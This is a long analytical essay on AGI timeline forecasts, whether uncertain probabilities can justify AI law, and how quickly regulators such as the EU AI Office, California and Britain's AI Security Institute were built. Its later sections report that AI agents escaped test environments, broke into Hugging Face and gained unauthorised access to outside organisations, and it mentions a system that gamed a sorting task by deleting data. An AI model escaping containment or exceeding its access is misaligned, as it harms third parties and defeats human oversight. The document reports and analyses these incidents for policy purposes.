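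Superforecasters' answers in LEAP's 2026 survey imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, twice the chance that the tournament's superforecasters gave for 2050. The definitions of AGI differ and the two groups may not contain the same people, but differences in wording probably can't explain such a large increase.

Some people still think AGI within a decade is next to impossible, and a panel's median can fail to reflect their view. Hanson, for example, wrote in 2017 of "many decades or centuries". If a fifth of a panel put the chance at zero and the rest at 15%, the average would still be 12%. The average would be close to zero only if nearly everyone on the panel shared the doubters' confidence.

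The table compares these forecasts' probabilities of AGI by 2036. Most of the figures are interpolated from published ones, so they are only approximate.

| Forecast | Date | What has to happen | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the persuasion tournament | 2022 | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | about 5% |
| AI Impacts survey, occupations | 2023 | Machines can be built to do any job better and more cheaply | just under 10% |
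| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | about 11% |
| AI Impacts survey, tasks | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | about 30% |
| Ord | March 2026 | AI could take over the world and is doubling the rate of progress | a little over 40% |

The two lowest figures come from before 2024. Anyone relying on them has to explain why forecasts from that time should outweigh what has happened since.

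### Whether late forecasters have been too slow

An 11% chance within ten years is probably too low if forecasters have usually expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and there is a good deal of evidence that they have. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* recounts that in 2022, AI researchers thought AI would not be able to write simple Python code until about 2027. It could certainly do so by 2024 and perhaps by 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier.

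According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. That gives no general reason to prefer the superforecasters' 1% to the specialists' 9%. But the tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so the overall scores are weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

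In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had joined LEAP in August 2025, and some of the forecasts he scored were his own.

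| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

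Todd had been more optimistic than most panelists about both tests, so the typical forecast was further off than his. He gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could tell whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. An advance that doubles a score from 2% to 4% would also take a score of 10% to 20%, but he had expected about 12%.

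Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts put the chance of this by 2040 at 30% or less. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by December 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

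People who follow AI closely have made predictions that looked wrong within weeks. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits predictions its author made in mid-January. By early March, the predicted length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time already looked clearly too low. The author later decided that another prediction, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, was also wrong, though on closer inspection that case was less clear.

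Other forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. They guessed too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, expecting 60% when the result was 72.6%. Their only large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

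Forecasters were also right about the economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. Overall, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the Kokotajlo group's scenario. But the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Todd's list of errors is also weaker evidence than its length suggests, because the errors are closer to one large mistake than to several independent ones. The same unexpected acceleration raised scores on mathematics, programming and other tests and brought in revenue, so someone who misjudged that trend would have been wrong on every measure.

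But the experts who answered LEAP's AGI question in spring 2026 were still underestimating AI progress. In the same survey, their median prediction was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the AI evaluator METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, so AI had already made most of the progress the experts expected for the year. Their median date for AI completing eight-hour tasks was 2030, while superforecasters predicted 2028.

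Among experts on the panel who took part in both the first and eighth surveys, the share who thought AI would most likely rank with electricity by 2040 had already risen from 38% to 53%. These experts answered before AI's results in mathematics that September. The panel has not updated its AGI dates since, because the ninth survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covered the harm AI might do instead.

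A simple way to adjust for the record of past forecasts is to shorten the experts' timelines. If AGI takes half as long to arrive as they expect, the true chance of it arriving within ten years is the chance they give for twenty.

| How much faster AGI comes than experts expect | Chance within five years | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | 2% | 11% |
| 1.5 times as fast | 6% | 23% |
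| Twice as fast | 11% | 33% |

Nobody knows which row is right. The forecasts that failed worst were mostly about tests with answers that are easy to check. AGI as LEAP defines it also requires work that is hard to score, such as persuading clients and managing people, and Kapoor and colleagues think AI's progress on that kind of work lags well behind. The accurate forecasts about employment also suggest that it takes time for AI with high test scores to do real jobs. Doubling the pace of the whole curve is therefore probably too much. Leaving it unchanged seems even less likely to be right, because that assumes experts who underestimated nearly every intermediate step will be right about the last one. A moderate correction would put the ten-year chance at around 20%.

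### Where early arrival is the central estimate

A growing number of forecasters think AGI will most likely arrive within ten years. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gives a median date of 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In January 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027.

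Todd adjusts company leaders' forecasts because what they said would happen in six months has tended to take six to 18 months. Nobody has tested whether the same correction works over longer periods. If it does, the end of Amodei's range moves from three years after he spoke to as many as nine, or about the start of 2034. A legislator who treats Amodei's dates as sales talk and triples the wait would therefore still expect AGI within the decade.

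The AI Futures Project now has some of the earliest dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) reported that their forecasts had become only slightly earlier. They had also found new ways to predict when AI would automate coding, and now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Their original method relied on the length of task that AI can complete, but they admitted that nobody knew what length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be.

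Three months later, the group moved its dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They meant, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group's members now gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. In March, Kokotajlo had given that second milestone a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029.

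The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. They then tried several simple extrapolations. Three put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July and December 2027, and another, based on how much AI researchers say the tools help them, put it in the middle of 2028.

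The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several draw on Anthropic's reports about its own work. METR's estimate is also loose, since METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. If AI's 80% share is applied to the logarithm of the speed-up, a doubling gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which matches the group's figure, but the bottom of METR's range gives only 1.2. When a model gave a measured result less than a 4% chance, either the measurement or the model may be wrong. The group published quickly because it considered the subject urgent, and said it had not reached strong conclusions about why its earlier model had failed.

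The forecast by Lifland and colleagues can matter even to a reader who doubts it. The curve fitted to LEAP's answers puts the chance of AGI before 2028 well under 1%, while Lifland and colleagues give a similar milestone something like 50%. A legislator who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the group is right, and otherwise trusts the LEAP panel, would put about 5% on such AI arriving before 2028. That is more than the panel's curve gives for the next five years.

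## Whether such estimates can justify law

A one in ten chance of AGI within ten years can support a law only if the estimate is somewhat reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Tokson was answering, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody can estimate a related probability, the chance of human extinction from AI, well enough for a government to act on it. They did not object to such forecasts as academic work or as a guide for private companies. But a government that restricts people has to explain why, and in their view a forecaster's guess does not provide that explanation.

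### Past cases, theory and judgement

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Someone always has to choose the class, and the choice matters more when an event is unlike anything before it. Two sensible choices might give accident estimates that differ by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. When people feared that Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so, but forecasters could still compare the case with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to show whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

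A good theory can support a risk estimate when there are no past cases to count, as it does for large asteroid impacts. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable theory for AI, where the risk depends on inventions and political choices. Some researchers have tried to predict AGI by assuming that it will need about as much computation as a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much less reliable than the asteroid model.

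That leaves personal judgement, and judgements about extinction differ widely. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the graph. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Well-known people disagree even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses from 0%, by the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to almost 100%, by Yudkowsky.

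The way a question is asked can affect an estimate more than the choice of expert. The blogger titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey in which college graduates gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers mentioned rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance that lightning will kill you, and asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. At least one of those answers must be wildly wrong, and the survey can't show which.

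### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Past scores are almost no evidence of a forecaster's skill with very rare events, so a government can't avoid this problem by trusting whoever has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor show why with a thought experiment. A perfect forecaster, F, knows the true probability of every event. Another forecaster, G, knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. If an event has a one in a million chance, G calls it one in a hundred, which is 10,000 times too high. Both forecast events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A referee gives them a logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever actually happened.

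F and G differ only on events with a true chance below 1%. These make up one event in a hundred, and even on them G's caution worsens its score only slightly. Averaged over all events, F's lead is about 0.01²/4, or 0.000025 points per forecast. Luck shifts the score on a single forecast by more than 10,000 times as much. The effect of luck on the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so it takes more than 10,000² forecasts to show clearly that F is better. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate around a hundred million, or around a trillion with the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

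The number is this large partly because F and G forecast different events, so one may get a luckier set than the other. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true chance below 1%, and the rest add nothing to the comparison. The problem is then much smaller, but it still can't be solved for extinction, because nobody can collect a thousand comparable cases.

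Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring rules encourage forecasters to give higher estimates. Anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, so a forecaster with only a rough idea of the risk does best to report a figure near the top of the range. This argument is less convincing, because the estimate that gets the best expected score is also the right one for policy. If you think the true risk is equally likely to be one in ten or one in 10,000, you get the best expected score by reporting the average, about 5%. You should also use that figure when deciding on precautions, since you think there is an even chance that the risk is one in ten.

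### The legitimacy objection

Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think a policy needs a better justification the more it burdens people and the more unevenly it does so. They doubt that a government could persuade the people and companies who benefit from open models to give them up because of a speculative risk.

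Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor returned to the subject in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), citing the campaign against SB 1047. Some of the bill's opponents were companies protecting their interests. Others were scholars and advocates of progress, many of whom, in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, thought the government was exceeding its authority. Their opposition shows that the case for the bill failed to persuade them, but they may still have been wrong to reject it.

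Tokson replies that this principle, taken seriously, would invalidate much existing law. Governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise figures for the risks, though he accepts that AI is more uncertain than any of these. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they want public reasons, not unanimous agreement. But a government that does nothing also owes reasons to the people at risk, who may reasonably reject a developer's belief that the danger is small. The principle favours developers only if limiting freedom needs a better justification than exposing people to risk does. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of evidence on whoever wants the restriction, and readers who share their liberalism will probably agree.

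The objection is much weaker against policies that build government capacity. A testing body costs taxpayers money but doesn't by itself stop anyone from publishing a model, and the pair accept that forecasts need less justification when a policy's stakes are lower.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that governments should act, but should reject restrictions on AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, such as technical expertise in government, transparency requirements, early warning systems and whistleblower protection. Winter and Bullock want much the same measures because they think transformative AI may come within ten years. A legislator could therefore accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about probabilities and still adopt most of what radical optionality requires.

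### Forecasting a date instead of a catastrophe

The 2024 essay is about extinction, and its authors support forecasts of AI milestones. Milestones are neither unique nor rare, so predicting several of them well is some evidence of a forecaster's skill. The essay discusses a Metaculus question on which more than 1,300 forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Its authors agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. They wrote that if they had accepted such a forecast for actual parity, they would have favoured making the safe transition to AGI a global priority. Their objection to AGI dates is therefore mainly about how AGI is defined, and LEAP has since used a much more demanding definition.

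Forecasters of AI progress can also find out that they were wrong. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo reviews his 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised that anyone who used the tournament's figures at all should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* (2025) makes that advice look poor on AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four tests of AI, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

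The same scores support Narayanan and Kapoor on extinction. Participants' accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so it did not help in choosing between high and low estimates.

Scoring forecasts may not settle the date of AGI either. In the survey of 2025 forecasts that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected this later. Two forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what those scores imply for real work. The survey's forecasters predicted most of the test scores well, but their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

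Estimates of the chance of AGI within ten years still vary less than estimates of the chance of extinction from AI. The forecasts for 2036 range from about 5% to a little over 40%, a factor of about eight, while the tournament's extinction estimates differed by a factor of more than 100. This advantage disappears over shorter periods, since the highest and lowest estimates for arrival before 2028 differ by a factor of more than 50.

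A legislator can use such a range without picking one number from it. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes interval probabilities, which risk scientists use when they lack reliable frequencies. In the earlier example, a $1 billion testing programme has a 25% chance of helping if AGI arrives in time. If the chance of arrival is 5%, the programme breaks even when success is worth $80 billion, and if it is 40%, $10 billion is enough. Anyone who values success at more than $80 billion can therefore support the programme at any estimate in that range.

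But the value of success also depends on how much harm AGI would do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the two parts of a risk with a standard identity:

E[*L*] = P(*E*) × E[*L* | *E*]

Here *L* is the loss, *E* is the event that could cause it, and the formula assumes no loss if *E* doesn't happen. If *E* is the arrival of AGI within ten years, forecasts of when AGI will arrive help estimate only the first factor, the probability of *E*. The second factor is the average loss if AGI arrives in that time. If most of that loss comes from extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies in full. It is weaker where the harm has precedents, as hacking does. Similarly, according to a review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, their argument does not extend to laws on the harms of current AI and its near successors, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

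Another objection, from a reader of the 2024 essay, is that AI risk has no baseline without precautions, because companies try to make their products controllable even without government action. Astronomers can calculate such a baseline for an asteroid, which will keep to its course if governments do nothing. Forecasters who estimate dates can partly avoid this problem by stating their assumptions. The AI Futures Project, for example, assumes that no government slows development.

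### Acting without a reliable number

In reply to the essay, Molly Hickman of Metaculus argued that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers, and that words leave more room for misunderstanding. When Narayanan and Kapoor mention a "negligible" risk, a reader can't tell whether they mean one in a thousand or one in a million. Hickman's best example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Commentators were still contradicting one another in the last weeks before it, and one headline on 9 February said that Russia would not invade. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. A government would have found those figures useful, even though nobody could have derived them from a formula.

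Wars have many precedents, so the example supports forecasts of AI milestones better than forecasts of extinction. Hickman partly allows for this, since she thinks extinction forecasts help policymakers mostly by identifying events that might come before a catastrophe, and that the exact percentages matter less.

Tokson thinks that even extinction estimates have some basis, because a forecaster can break the danger into steps that have precedents, estimate the chance of each step, and multiply those chances together. For example, AI already beats people at chess and Go. One system trained to sort data quickly deleted the data instead, because that was quickest. Humans and invasive species have driven many less capable species extinct.

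Multiplying probabilities can give badly wrong results, however. Titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each remaining stage. Silver probably overlooked how closely the stages were connected, since a candidate strong enough to survive the early ones was likely to survive the rest. Tokson's precedents are reasons to take the danger seriously, but any estimate of the chance of extinction is still a guess.

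Unreliable estimates may be too low as well as too high. In his Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander mocks the argument that because nobody can predict what AI will do, it will be fine. He says people reasoned the same way about timing for years, assuming that AI was far off because nobody could date its arrival, when it could also have been close. He also shows how easily people can get the answer they want by choosing a reference class. About a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture have not killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But early humans replaced their less intelligent predecessors about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%.

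Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit this fallacy, because they never conclude that AI is safe. But they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and a reader of the essay asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. *AI as Normal Technology* gives their reasons, including that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would leave society dependent on those companies' security. Their arguments about how the harm might happen are sensible, but supporters of restrictions have arguments of that kind too.

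The same reader thought policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Some of the pair's proposals may fail that test. For example, the pair recommend cautiously promoting open models for now, while accepting that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Technical expertise in government does more good than harm whether the risk is low or high.

### Whether the reply proves too much

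If ignorance and a possible disaster were enough to justify a law, governments would have to legislate against any disaster a worried person could imagine. In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben recalls a 2008 lawsuit against CERN, the European physics laboratory, over its plan to switch on the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists later used the collider to confirm that the Higgs boson exists. Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about AI to Pascal's wager, in which even a minute chance that God exists justifies belief because the possible loss is infinite.

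Some defenders of precaution invite this objection. The philosopher Richard Chappell argues in *X-Risk Agnosticism* that an undecided person should spread their belief over several ways of estimating a risk. If you give 10% of your confidence to a method that puts the risk at one in ten, your overall estimate is at least 1%, however low the other methods put it. That is correct, but only if the pessimistic method deserves 10% of your confidence, and ignorance alone doesn't justify a minimum of 1%. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years, because a lower figure would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his is 700 times too high. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* points out that 20 coins will all land on heads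 less than once in a million tries.

The estimates of early AGI are based on observed progress as well as modesty about what can be predicted. They come from people who follow the technology, and the estimates have changed as it has passed many intermediate steps, often sooner than expected.

A low probability is no reason to ignore a danger if the estimate is well founded. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, by Gregory Lewis, gives the example of jet engines, which fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet pilots train for such failures throughout their careers. Astronomers look for asteroids that could destroy civilisation, though the chance of such an impact is at most about one in a million per century. Lewis suggests that nobody should dismiss a risk of one in a million or more as Pascalian. In a comment on the post, Chappell adds that even smaller probabilities can be respectable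 if good evidence supports them. The suspicious ones are both tiny and invented, and could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

If forecasts of about a one in ten chance of AGI within ten years are ten times too high, the true chance is still about 1%, and no airline would accept a 1% chance of a crash. It is also much easier to show that a forecaster gives one in ten too freely than to show the same for a much smaller probability. Suppose a forecaster gives the same probability to many unrelated events and none happens. The table shows how many events it takes before that result would have less than about a 5% chance if the forecaster were right.

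| Probability given to each event | Failures needed to discredit it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

History also limits how many catastrophes can be said to have a one in ten chance per decade. If ten unrelated catastrophes each had that chance, about one would happen every decade, and people would have noticed. But history does little to limit claims about much smaller risks, because even a thousand imagined catastrophes at one in a million each would add up to only about a 0.1% chance per decade.

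AGI could arrive without a catastrophe, though, and a law might make no difference to the outcome. In *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* (2026), Elliott Thornley argues that a gamble is Pascalian when your action has only a tiny chance of changing anything, however large or small the danger itself. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years and, if it arrives, a 1% chance of causing a disaster that a prepared government could prevent. If the preparation has a 10% chance of working, the chance that it prevents a disaster is one in 10,000, well above Lewis's threshold. If the 1% is really one in 100,000, the result is one in ten million. The case for a licensing system that only the risk of extinction could justify depends heavily on the chance of disaster, the one figure here that nobody can measure, while the case for a testing body that also helps hospitals prepare for new hacking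 tools depends on it much less.

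## How long it takes to build a working institution

The claim that competent institutions take years to build is easier to check than a forecast of AGI, because governments keep dated records. Legislators have to pass a rule, the rule has to come into force, and officials have to learn to enforce it well, so a lead time that stops at the day the law passed is too short. The first two steps have recorded dates, but whether enforcement is competent is a matter of judgement.

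### The EU's AI Act

EU leaders asked for a clear definition of high-risk AI in October 2020, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, and the European Commission proposed a law six months later. The dates below also come from EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD*, the official record of each legislative step, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

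| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the AI Act | April 2021 | |
| Council, which represents national governments, agrees its position | December 2022 | 1 year 7 months |
| Parliament votes on its amendments | June 2023 | 2 years 1 month |
| Council and Parliament reach a deal | December 2023 | 2 years 7 months |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
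| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside other products apply | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

Parliament and the Council spent more than two years settling their own positions, then six months reaching a deal. Most of the time before the Act entered into force was therefore spent deciding what each side wanted, and a government can't easily speed that up by hiring more officials.

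Five years may overstate how long it takes to regulate the most advanced models, since the 2021 proposal had no section on them. The Commission had enforcement powers about 32 months after the deal of December 2023. That includes a deliberate one-year delay from August 2025, during which companies had duties but the Commission could not yet investigate or fine them. But lawmakers saved time by adding the section to a bill already well advanced. A legislature starting with nothing would probably need more than 32 months, though perhaps less than five years if it wrote a narrower law.

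Waiting for technical standards can delay a law after it has passed. A company that follows the official standards for high-risk AI can presume that it complies with the EU AI Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) reports that the Commission requested these standards in May 2023, before the Act passed, and wanted them by April 2025. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until the standards and the bodies that check compliance were ready. The final amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months.

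The EU's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the Commission's AI Office can demand a developer's documents, then test the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and finally order the developer to fix, restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion.

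The AI Office was still building up the staff to use these powers when enforcement began. It had 145 employees, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Commission had asked for 38 more people to handle enforcement, but hiring them depended on the 2027 budget. A report from the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The office also relies on a panel of 60 independent scientists, which had only recently held its first meeting (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

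The first serious case came in July 2026, days before the AI Office gained its powers. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said the same month that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies and were a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

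Three weeks is quick for a new regulator, but sending letters is the easiest of its powers to use. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act even covers models that escape during company testing. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic in late November how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected. Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked the EU to build the capacity to check what companies tell it, because the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations.

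The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, gives some idea of how long the next stage might take. Its main duties began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter. The first fine, €120 million against X, came in December 2025, 28 months after the duties began. At the same pace, the AI Office would issue its first fine around the end of 2028, more than seven years after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The AI Office may well be slower, because the team enforcing the platform law was larger and had years of experience in competition cases. But companies may change their behaviour long before anyone fines them, as Christoph thinks the platforms did.

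### California's narrower law

California moved much faster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) says SB 53 pares back the earlier bill and builds on a June 2025 report by a state working group. Most of SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, 15 months after the veto and about 23 months after legislators published the text of SB 1047.

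A disclosure law is easier to write than a licensing system, and the legislature had already spent most of 2024 arguing about the subject. The vetoed bill therefore shortened the lead time of the law that replaced it, which did some good even for people who thought the bill premature. A government could get some of the same benefit by drafting a law and holding hearings before it intends to pass anything.

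Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* says the office will publish its first annual summaries in 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how useful the reports are. According to the Governor of California (2025), a state department must recommend updates every year to keep the law current, and the attorney general can seek penalties from companies that violate the law.

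The response of California's attorney general to the Hugging Face attack was quicker than anything in Europe. He opened an investigation in September 2026, issued a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, less than four months after the company announced the incident. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports some of the investigators' findings from the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Boone quotes the company's reply that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

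The suit alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, and both kinds of claim are much older than any law on AI. California's unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices in general, so a prosecutor can also use newer statutes to support a claim. The suit is good evidence for Ball's view that existing law can deal with many problems in the meantime, because an established office with experienced lawyers and the power to compel evidence could act without a new institution. But the office acted after the attack, and the court has not yet decided whether OpenAI did anything wrong or must change how it tests models.

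### A testing body without powers

The fastest case is Britain's AI Security Institute. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the general-purpose models behind chatbots, and by June it had appointed a leader, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. In May 2024, 13 months after the announcement, the institute published its first test results, on five leading models. Later that year it worked with its American counterpart to test a new version of Anthropic's Claude before release.

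The institute still had that role two years later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists it among the organisations that tried to defeat the safeguards of the Fable 5 model in the weeks before launch. Anthropic's choice to use the institute is some evidence that the institute is competent, though the company also had an interest in showing that outsiders had examined the model.

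Ministers could build the institute this quickly because they didn't need Parliament to pass a law. It had money, political support and freedom to recruit from the industry, but no legal power to demand a model or stop its release. Its speed therefore shows how fast a government can acquire expertise, but not that a regulator with binding powers could be ready as quickly. That is the more relevant lesson for the measures Winter and Bullock favour.

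### Nuclear weapons and ordinary agencies

International institutions have taken much longer to build than domestic ones. The United States had a domestic nuclear authority 17 months after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in the summer of 1946, and a civilian commission took over the nuclear programme from the army in January 1947. In 1946 the United States also proposed an international body to control dangerous nuclear materials, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. President Eisenhower revived the idea of an international agency in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency came into being in July 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. By then the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons.

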